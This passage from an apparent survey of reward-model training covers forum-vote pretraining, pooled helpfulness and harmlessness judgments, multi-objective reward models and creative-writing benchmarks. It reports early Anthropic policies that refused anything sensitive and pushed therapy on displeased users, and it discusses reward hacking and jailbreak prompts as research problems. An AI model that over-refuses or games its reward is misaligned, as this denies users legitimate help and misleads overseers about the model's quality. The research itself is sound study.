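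The subject of the questions made almost no difference. Models trained only on votes about mathematics, or only on those about programming, did as well on general conversation as one trained on the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences do not depend on the subject. Their comparison supports this only within one forum, because moving from Stack Exchange to Reddit lowered the score on the chatbot users' choices by 7.7 points. The community and its rules mattered far more than the topic, which may also help explain why Reddit votes on engineering answers helped so little with either engineering or cooking advice.

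The researchers then collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once. They followed three kinds of test as training progressed:

- Adversarial tests contrast a good response with one that reads well but contains a planted error or misses the question. Models of every size improved steadily as they saw more votes.
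- Objective tests contrast correct and incorrect answers to questions in mathematics, programming and science. The 72B model improved on all of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5B model did not improve on any.
- Subjective tests contain the choices of chatbot users, of trained annotators or of GPT-4. No model kept improving, and some got worse.

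Model size probably matters on the objective tests because votes don't include the reason an answer is right. A voter who knows some algebra can reject a faulty proof, but a model trained on the votes needs enough algebraic ability to identify what the winning answers have in common.

The 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. However, training on 5 million pairs was already enough to substantially benefit later fine-tuning.

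### Why the subjective tests did not improve

The researchers' main explanation is style. Early in training, the models relied on length even more than the voters did. They correctly predicted the voters' choice on 82% of held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which voters preferred the shorter one. With further training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose, so the models gradually stopped relying on length. If the people or models whose judgments a test uses favor long answers, a reward model that has lost this bias will score worse on it.

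To check this, Wang and colleagues separated style from content. For each pair in a test, they took the reward model's score difference $D$ and a list $Z$ of four style differences: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They then fitted

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z\big)$$

to the test's own labels. The term with $Z$ accounts for whatever taste in style the test has, which leaves $D$ to account for the rest. With this correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the chatbot users' choices, as one would expect if style had hidden part of its advantage.

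A best-of-n experiment also supports this. The reward models picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and their picks became shorter as training continued. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to prefer concise answers, the 72B model's picks improved until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge simply chooses the best output, its picks were best after 0.6 million pairs.

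Style cannot be the whole explanation, because more votes did not improve the results even with the correction. On the trained annotators' judgments, more votes brought no improvement even without the correction, and applying it hardly changed the results. *WorldPM 72B*, the published model's description, suggests more broadly that a subjective verdict averages many qualities, and that more votes help with some and hurt with others. That would produce a flat result, but the researchers measured only two of these qualities, length and formatting.

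Mistakes in the tests are another possible cause. In one example, a chatbot user preferred a "proof" of a false statement about divisibility to a response that disproved it with a counterexample. The vote-trained model scored the correct response higher (0.76 versus −1.84 for the false proof), which counted as an error on the test. Such cases limit how high any accurate reward model can score, though they don't explain why some scores fell.

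### What a vote measures besides quality

An answer posted in the first hour has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day. Forums also tend to show popular answers first, so an early lead brings more readers and more votes. A joke can get more votes than a careful reply, and a community may reward answers it agrees with. Voters chose to read the thread and may not have had the problem the answer is supposed to solve.

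Comparing only answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's popularity. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the source of the engineering and cooking pairs, also corrects for timing by keeping only pairs in which the later answer scored higher. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities. The timing rule discards every pair in which the earlier answer scored higher because it was better, and it does not correct for votes given to jokes or shared opinions. WorldPM's pairs are not corrected for timing and depend only on upvotes minus downvotes, with the questioner's acceptance counted as one more upvote.

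Training on pairs with a clear winner did not consistently improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs decided by one or two votes and on pairs decided by 11 or more. Their accuracy in predicting the chatbot users' choices was 63.1% and 62.5%, respectively. Training on the narrowly decided pairs gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (79.9% compared with 85.2%) but higher accuracy on RM-Bench.

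The researchers also tried to remove noise with an existing reward model, keeping only the pairs where its ranking matched the votes. This raised the Quora model's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% but hardly changed the results for Stack Exchange, whose moderators already remove many poor answers. Models trained on the rejected Stack Exchange pairs were wrong about as often as the others were right, and in the most extreme group their accuracy on RewardBench was 15.8%. Wang and colleagues infer that the rejected votes reflect real preferences that conflict with the reward model's rankings, and they advise against filtering.

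That inference doesn't follow, because random votes would have given the same result. The filter would still have sorted the pairs into those that matched the reward model's preferences and those that contradicted them, and a model trained on the second group would have learned those preferences in reverse. The experiment shows that filtering replaces the voters' standard with the reward model's, as the researchers also point out. It cannot show whether the discarded votes were noise or reflected the voters' actual preferences.

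Some projects use votes because they reflect a community's taste. *LLUMI* (2026) trains a model to answer posts in Reddit's mental health communities and assumes that votes there show which replies members find supportive. Some of its 4,390 preference pairs come from votes, and the rest treat the two top human comments as better than the model's own replies. A second round of DPO then uses human evaluations. Training on the pairs that reject the model's replies risks teaching it to sound like a Reddit user without making it more supportive.

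### What the target labels still have to supply

To measure how much the vote stage is worth, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72B model on three assistant datasets of very different sizes, with and without the votes first. The datasets were HelpSteer2 (the predecessor of HelpSteer3), UltraFeedback and a large public mixture. The table gives the average change in accuracy due to the votes, in percentage points, after correction for style:

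| Kind of test | 7,000 target pairs | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Adversarial (3) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Safety (4) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The votes helped most when target labels were scarce. With 100,000 or more target labels, the votes slightly lowered accuracy on the adversarial and safety tests (negative transfer), though losses this small could be due to chance. The three datasets differ in more than size, so the number of labels may not be the only reason for the pattern.

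On two of the adversarial tests, the vote-trained model scored about 90% before it saw any assistant judgments. Fine-tuning on those judgments lowered one of these scores to between 79% and 85%, erasing something useful the model had learned from the votes. On safety, the larger models became worse late in vote training at accepting harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game.

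Training a reward model on votes also improved the policy trained with it. The researchers trained two 72B reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, after first training one of them on votes, and used each to train a 32B model with GRPO. Adding the votes raised the policy's score from 56.63 to 64.51 on programming and from 73.52 to 78.07 on creative writing, but only from 90.90 to 91.04 on AlpacaEval. The programming and creative writing tests are in-house tests modeled on Arena Hard, whose judge scores concise answers higher, as the vote-trained reward models do.

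Votes were most useful for judging correctness, which developers can increasingly check without a reward model, by running a program or comparing a result with the known answer. Developers still need a reward model for tone, tact and other matters of taste, where Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to help more than additional votes.

Developers can now also use other data for the first stage. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 26 million pairs, more than WorldPM used, selected by people and by language models that follow people's judgments. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) replaces votes with pretraining that teaches a model to tell policies apart, but still trains the model afterward on 150,000 examples that people labeled. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* uses no judgments. It builds pairs from the beginnings and continuations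 of web documents, and 11 million tokens of mathematical text were enough for steady gains on RewardBench.

Target labels can also be used to decide which source judgments to trust. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every source pair $i$ a weight $w_i$ and train the reward model on

$$L^{w}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

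where $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on pair $z_i$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. All weights start at 1. After a stretch of training, the method calculates how a slightly larger weight on each pair would have changed the loss on the target labels. It lowers the weights of pairs that made the target loss worse, raises the others, and continues.

The source was 155,577 choices by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the target was judgments of answers in mathematics, science and programming. Using weights reduced the loss on held-out target pairs from 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, to 0.557. The best use of a fixed number of target pairs was to set aside 250 for choosing the weights and add the rest to the training data, rather than train directly on all of them. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved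 models of up to 7 billion.

Driss and colleagues study the same problem, though they did not test forum votes. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that a small set of target labels can be enough to identify which source examples lack a bias, even when it is too small to undo that bias once the model has learned it. The method can lower the weight of a vote for the funniest answer to zero but not below. If no voter ever rewarded tact, the model has to learn it from the target labels.

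## Helpfulness and harmlessness judgments pooled in one model

Models are usually trained on votes first and assistant judgments second. Joint training, also called multi-task reward learning, instead uses judgments from several tasks at once, in the hope that learning each task will improve the model's scores on the others. The main danger is that two tasks reward opposite things. Anthropic had this problem when training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

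### Opposite instructions

Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies through nearly the same interface for both datasets. They picked the more helpful and honest reply for Anthropic Helpful and the more harmful one for Anthropic Harmless, where the reply they didn't pick counted as better. In both cases, the conversation continued from the reply they picked. The main experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

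A good plan for a robbery is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. A refusal therefore tends to lose in the helpfulness dataset and win in the harmlessness dataset, so the two datasets give a model opposite training signals about refusing.

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of judgment scored far below 50% on the other kind, because what they had learned applied to the other dataset in reverse.

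This doesn't prove that the two groups of raters would disagree about the same pair, because the prompts differed as well. Length may explain part of the result, since raters tended to prefer longer responses in one dataset and shorter ones in the other. The reversal does not appear in every experiment. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a reward model trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness data was right on 49.5% of helpfulness pairs, about the same as guessing.

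Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved the problem for the large reward models. They did well on both kinds of pairs over a wide range of mixtures, and their accuracy dropped steeply only when one kind was almost absent. Small models were more sensitive to the proportions.

Bai and colleagues also pooled Anthropic's judgments with OpenAI's judgments of Reddit summaries, which they rewrote as chats. Large reward models trained on the pool were as accurate on each kind of pair as models trained on that kind alone, so pooling different tasks is not a problem in itself. Requests for summaries are easy to recognize, and people rating summaries have no reason to reward a refusal.

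### An assistant that recommended therapy

The first policies trained on the pooled judgments were less successful. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a policy can score high on harmlessness just by recognizing harmful requests and saying it can't answer, whereas being helpful takes skill. During training, harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparison data while helpfulness scores were still in the middle.

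More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Workers always continued with the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what a good reply looks like later in a hostile conversation. The researchers wanted the assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining its objection and trying to change the other person's mind. They recommend that others have workers pick the best reply instead.

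The paper's partial remedy was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This left the judgments unchanged, so the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness can reappear in the policy even when the reward model ranks both kinds of pairs well.

Crowdworkers found the later policies trained on both criteria very helpful and much harder to provoke than policies trained on helpfulness alone. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also describes the combined policy as significantly more harmless. It is less clear whether training on both criteria reduced helpfulness. On requests written by professional writers, crowdworkers preferred the combined policy's replies to the writers' own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only policy. But the helpfulness-only policy ranked higher for helpfulness in other comparisons. The writers'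 requests were mostly easy and harmless, so they rarely brought helpfulness and harmlessness into conflict.

### When one score can fit both criteria

Whether a single score can serve two opposed criteria depends on whether the prompt shows which one applies. Suppose raters compare working instructions with a polite refusal on two prompts:

- "I locked my keys in my car. How do I get in?" Helpfulness raters judge this one, and 90% prefer the instructions.
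- "How do I get into my neighbor's car without him noticing?" Harmlessness raters judge this one, and 90% prefer the refusal.

A reward model that takes the prompt as input can fit both groups exactly. It scores the instructions 2.20 higher than the refusal on the first prompt and 2.20 lower on the second, because $\sigma(2.20) = 0.90$.

Now suppose both users had simply typed "How do I get into a locked car?" The reward model sees the same prompt and the same two replies in both cases, so it can learn only one score difference $d$. If a share $w$ of the pairs comes from helpfulness raters, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

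$$\sigma(d) = 0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w)$$

The results for different kinds of training are:

| Training data | Score of instructions minus refusal | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, prompt type visible | +2.20 or −2.20 | 90% | 90% |
| Both kinds equally, type hidden | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Three-quarters helpfulness, type hidden | +0.85 | 90% | 10% |
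| Helpfulness only | +2.20 | 90% | 10% |

The last row assumes that the model learned to prefer instructions to refusals for every prompt, and it resembles Anthropic's below-chance result. A larger network or more data from the same raters would not change the two rows with hidden types, because the formula already gives the best possible fit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that influences the judgments but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's instructions or identity. They prove that, with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training on pooled judgments ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a rater prefers it to another response, averaged over the alternatives.

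Ranking by this count ignores how much better one response is than another. For example, suppose 80% of the judgments follow a criterion on which the instructions are better by 0.1, and 20% follow one on which they are worse by 1. On average the instructions are worse by 0.12, but they win 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores them higher. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many there are. Ordinary regression on numerical ratings can recover it, which is a reason to collect ratings when criteria conflict.

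### Jailbreaks as a hidden criterion

Some users hide the type of prompt on purpose. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse, often by making the request look like ordinary work. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave reward models pairs of a safe and a harmful reply to such prompts and counted how often the harmful one scored higher:

| Trained on | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
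|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgments | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding harmlessness judgments to the helpfulness judgments lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points, a case of negative transfer. The combined model also chose the harmful reply far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness.

To detect such conflicts, the researchers had the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring $A$ is

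$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that one criterion favors and the other condemns should get a large $s$. The researchers then calculated what share of the total variation in scores comes from differences between responses, as opposed to the spread within each response's own range. This share was 0.89 for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning before pooling two datasets, even without knowing what instructions the raters had.

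The range can also make the reward model more cautious. In another version, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, the harmful reply had the higher average score 32.1% of the time. Using the bottom 1% point of each range as the score reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The method assumes that the developer wants to judge replies by their worst case, which suits safety but would be a strange way to settle a conflict between, say, brevity and detail.

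### Weights and separate models

The simplest remedy is to adjust how much each kind of judgment counts:

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

Anthropic had fewer harmlessness comparisons than helpfulness comparisons, and giving the harmlessness data a weight $\lambda$ of 2 or 3 produced better average accuracy than a weight of 1. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and by 1.5% for the largest. Weighting helps when one dataset would otherwise dominate training. It cannot resolve a conflict between raters that the prompt doesn't reveal, because changing $\lambda$ only changes which raters' judgments the model predicts incorrectly.

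Meta chose to train two reward models for its Llama 2 assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and also recorded how much better the preferred response was. Neither model learned from only one kind of data. The helpfulness model's training set was about half helpfulness judgments, with the rest drawn from safety judgments and public datasets. The safety model's training set was 90% safety and harmlessness judgments and 10% helpfulness judgments. Their pairwise accuracies were:

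| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response "significantly better" | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, one response "significantly better" | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each model was better at its own task, and Meta suggests that the tension between the two aims may make it harder for a single model to learn both. But the helpfulness model, which was trained on a more even mixture of data, trailed the safety model by only 1.7 points on safety. The safety model trailed by more on helpfulness, where it often failed even on clear cases. A single model trained on a balanced mixture might have come close to each model on its own task.

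The 10% of the safety model's training data that came from helpfulness judgments especially helped it judge pairs in which both responses were safe. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data, so raters must often have decided on grounds other than safety. Meta also saw no negative transfer from the public datasets, which included Anthropic's judgments and forum votes, and kept them in the mixture.

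With two reward models, a developer still has to decide how much each score counts. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes the usual approach, which is to train a policy on a weighted sum of the scores. Repeating this with different weights gives the developer or user a set of policies to choose from. Ideally, these form a Pareto front, where no policy can improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. However, a policy trained with fixed weights makes the same trade-off on every prompt, whether it is about algebra or explosives.

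### Separate outputs and a gate

A reward model can also use one shared network with a separate output for each criterion. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $f(x,y)$, and each output $k$ uses its own weights $v_k$ to compute the score $v_k \cdot f(x,y)$. Judgments for every criterion improve the shared network, which may learn, for instance, to detect whether a text contains usable instructions. One output can then reward this feature while another penalizes it.

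*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a single model trained on eight datasets to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Unlike a simple choice between two responses, numerical ratings also show how much better one response is than the other.

To turn the ratings into one score, ArmoRM uses a gate, a small network that reads only the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights $g_k(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1:

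$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

The second formula corrects for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers chose each $\lambda_k$ to make the corrected rating uncorrelated with verbosity. They trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept the rest of the network fixed.

In the car example, suppose the instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0. With equal weights, the instructions get 0.5 and the refusal gets 0.6, so the refusal wins for both users. If a gate puts 90% of the weight on helpfulness for the owner of the car, the instructions win by 0.82 to 0.28. If it puts 90% on safety for the curious neighbor, the refusal wins by 0.92 to 0.18, so each user gets the appropriate reply. The gate cannot help if both prompts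 are identical, because it would give them identical weights. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, notes that no single scoring rule describes ArmoRM, because its weights change with the prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model whose network it reuses. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat and from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Because both models use the same network, the gain came from the new outputs and the gate, together with the extra data used to train them, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

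The use of ratings may explain much of this success. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared ratings with pairwise preferences using two versions of HelpSteer2 that contain the same responses. Across many base models, reward models trained on the ratings performed much better, although earlier work had found little difference at around 70 billion parameters.

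### General judgments first, specific ones second

Developers can also avoid the conflict by training a reward model on general judgments and then making a separate copy for each specific criterion. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested this on four simulated domains in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 requests as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet, and also kept an ordinary answer to each request. Each role represented one domain, in which its answer counted as better than the other four.

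These criteria conflict by design. On the same prompt, the manager's answer beats the poet's in the business domain but loses to it in literature.

The general stage used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, or those plus two other datasets. These are the pairwise accuracies after the domain stage, in percent, for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters:

| General judgments used first | Academic | Business | Entertainment | Literature and art | Average |
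|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.87 | 72.33 | 85.27 | 80.11 | 77.89 |
| Anthropic's | 80.94 | 78.16 | 88.29 | 84.91 | 83.07 |
| Anthropic's and two other datasets | 81.39 | 76.00 | 87.61 | 83.62 | 82.16 |

Training on Anthropic's judgments raised the average by 5.18 points, though those judgments did not assess whether a response sounded like a poet or a manager. Adding more general data lowered the average slightly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the general data matters as well as the amount. The domain stage may also have been too short. It was one pass over the data with a very low learning rate, so the general stage may have helped partly by giving the new scoring layer more training.

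Training on a domain also made the reward models less accurate on general judgments. To limit this, the researchers added a second loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. Giving this loss a weight of 0.1 preserved much more of the general accuracy and barely affected the domain accuracy, but a weight of 1 interfered with learning the domain.

Nobody judged any of the domain answers, so the test mainly measures whether a reward model can detect a style that ChatGPT was told to imitate. Real managers might prefer the researcher's answer. The staged method also requires choosing which copy to use for each request, which is easy for a company with one product and harder for a general assistant.

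### Learning a reward model for unseen criteria

All these methods need judgments for each criterion. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) needs no judgments from the target because it uses meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that the result works well on a new one. Jia's method adjusts the reward model until policies trained with it order the source pairs correctly, whereas ordinary training adjusts the reward model to order them correctly itself.

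Each round of training has two steps. The first picks a source task and trains a policy on example responses $y$ from that task, giving more weight to those with a high reward:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If $\beta$ is 1, a response with a reward of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The second step tests the policy on that task's preference pairs:

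$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

The reward model affects this loss only through the policy it helped to train. The method traces that effect back through the policy's training steps and changes the reward model to reduce the loss. For a new task, the developer needs example responses but no judgments, and repeats only the first step.

Jia reports that the method outperforms several strong baselines on 22 held-out distributions, four for writing text with a given sentiment and 18 for answering questions. The paper also proves how quickly training converges, but the proof assumes that the policy's loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), which is not true of neural networks. Like ANCHOR and DIAL, the method uses no target judgments that could reveal a reversed criterion, although the example responses may hint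 at one.

### Joint training on unfamiliar prompts

Pooling might also make a reward model more reliable on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The most direct recent evidence comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method, SMORM, trains one shared network on preference pairs and numerical ratings together:

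$$L = -\log\sigma\big(u\cdot[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)]\big) + \big\|V f(x',y') - a\big\|^2$$

Here $u$ produces the ordinary preference score, $V$ produces the predicted ratings and $a$ contains the actual ratings. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

The researchers tested for reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being better. They trained reward models on a public collection of about 80,000 pairs and on HelpSteer2's ratings, then used them on prompts from another collection. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained on judgments from that other collection, measured the true quality of the responses.

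The reward models in these tests had 2 billion parameters. A model trained to generate text as well as score it helped in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n the responses it selected got worse as n grew. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked well in reinforcement learning but did worse than a single ordinary reward model in best-of-n, because the model trained on ratings was weak. SMORM kept improving the responses in both tests. Its preference score alone worked about as well as the average of all its outputs, so training on the ratings had apparently improved the shared network.

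Both kinds of output also improved on RewardBench. With 40,000 pairs, adding HelpSteer2's ratings raised the small model's preference accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% overall and from 66.2% to 81.1% on safety. Adding the pairs to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of its predicted ratings from 66.0% to 79.9%. Despite the higher averages, accuracy on difficult chat fell in two of the four such comparisons, by 1.7 and 4.1 points.

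These results support pooling criteria that mostly agree. The paper's first theorem guarantees a minimum average rating for a response with a high preference score. It assumes that preferences and average ratings are positively correlated, which is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where a correct and coherent response is usually preferred. The assumption would fail if robbery plans were rated for helpfulness but compared for harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues did not test opposed criteria, and they used a model rather than people to judge quality on the unfamiliar prompts.

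### How much larger models can absorb

A common response to concerns about conflicting criteria is that larger models can learn them all. Anthropic's results with mixed data support this. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) also supports it. The paper trained reward models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on varied human feedback, and the larger models handled the conflicts when they had enough data, while the smaller ones had difficulty.

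Bai and colleagues suggest that a large reward model first identifies the kind of request and then applies the appropriate standard. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation was from those of typical helpfulness prompts. In the best case, a random harmlessness prompt was farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method had used no harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, this rose to about 94%. Larger models separated the two kinds of prompt better, so they had more of the information needed to choose a standard.

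In the new-collection test of SMORM, the ordinary reward model also showed no clear reward hacking once it had 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion. Increasing model size seems to reduce several of the problems the special methods address, so results from small models probably overstate how much pooling harms today's much larger models.

However, a larger model helps only if the input contains the information it needs. It can detect that a question about a locked car mentions a neighbor, but it can't determine which instructions a rater had if two raters saw the same text. Developers can avoid this problem with little effort by recording each rater's instructions during data collection and including them in the reward model's input. The RMGAP results suggest that reward models may still fail to use those instructions.

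## General preference data applied to creative writing

Most public preference data comes from tasks such as answering questions, writing code and refusing dangerous requests, where one response is often wrong, incomplete or unsafe. Readers may clearly prefer one short story to another even when neither contains errors. If general preference data also taught a reward model to recognize which story readers prefer, developers of writing assistants would not need to pay people to compare stories. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

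### What remains when both texts are correct

A reward model can score well on an ordinary test without being able to judge style. Suppose an error or omission decides 90% of the pairs in a test, and a reward model gets all of these right and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy would be 95%, the figure Ying and colleagues give for reward models on RewardBench's objective tasks. On pairs without errors or omissions, the same model would score 50%. If the texts in each pair are also the same length, it can't do better by picking the longer one, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from recognizing originality, style or emotional effect.

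To build such pairs, two writing instructors drafted prompts in 51 categories, from fantasy stories to résumés. One prompt asks for a poem about a broken refrigerator that a grandmother uses as a cupboard. Twenty language models wrote five texts for each prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators graded each text from 0 to 3, where 1 means formulaic, 2 competent but predictable, and 3 creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favored the same text, the grades were at least one point apart and the texts were similar in length.

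The separation is incomplete. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. The typical rejected Chinese text scored 1, a grade that also covers awkward wording and answers in the wrong language. These differences should have made the test easier for a reward model that detects errors or favors longer texts.

### One model behind the headline

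Ying and colleagues compared score-only reward models, the kind described so far, with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning about two responses and then name the better one. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Score-only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Score-only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | Score-only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
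| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | Score-only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The score-only models averaged 52.7%, which the researchers call indistinguishable from chance. RM-Mistral is a clear exception, because guessing would almost never produce 62.6% on 1,200 pairs. AceMath was built to judge mathematics, so its failure is weak evidence about general preference data. AceMath's English scores also match Skywork Gemma's in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the other, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

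The abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models, but only one of the three reached it, and only in English. The other two did no better in English than RM-Mistral. The two generative models with 7 billion parameters were 25 points apart, more than the 15 points between the English averages of the two types of reward model. The discussion section's figure of 62.5% for the best bilingual reward model conflicts with the paper's table. The top model's 85.9% on English scripts does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 23, the number of pairs implied by the other models' scores. The 81.8% may be correct, but it needs replication before it can support a conclusion about generative models in general.

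The reported range between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both figures are for Chinese poetry, from different score-only models. The percentages imply only 11 pairs, of which one model got two right and the other nine. A model that guessed would score at least this far from 50% about 7% of the time, and the table has more than a hundred genre scores. The results for English scripts are a little more convincing, because 13 of the 14 general language models that the researchers also used as judges scored below 50% on them.

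These language models averaged 53.9% overall. Writing out reasoning did not reliably raise their scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which has no separate reasoning stage, scored 68.7%.

### What judgments of stories add

A developer can instead train on preferences between stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, took theirs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members answer a prompt with a story and vote on each other's work. They kept only pairs in which the story posted later still had a clear lead in votes. They also dropped pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

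Before training, Llama 3.1 8B picked the more popular story in 58% of the test pairs. A score-only reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 78% after training on the story pairs. The best judge without this training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, so using a much stronger general model gave about three-quarters of the same improvement.

Careful selection mattered more than the number of training pairs. With a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy leveled off at 65% when Fein and colleagues ignored posting times and at 70% when they did not balance lengths, even though these less strictly filtered training sets had between 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs.

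The trained reward model did much worse on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model chose the best and the worst. Crowdworkers comparing the two preferred the model's top choice only 56.4% of the time, according to the 2026 version of Fein and colleagues' paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the crowdworkers' choices. Both the writers and the raters had changed, so either could explain the drop from 78%.

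One reason may be that language models have trouble distinguishing between machine-written stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's grades for stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity. On some dimensions, the grading model gave every machine-written story the same grade, even though several models had written them.

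### Choosing one story out of four

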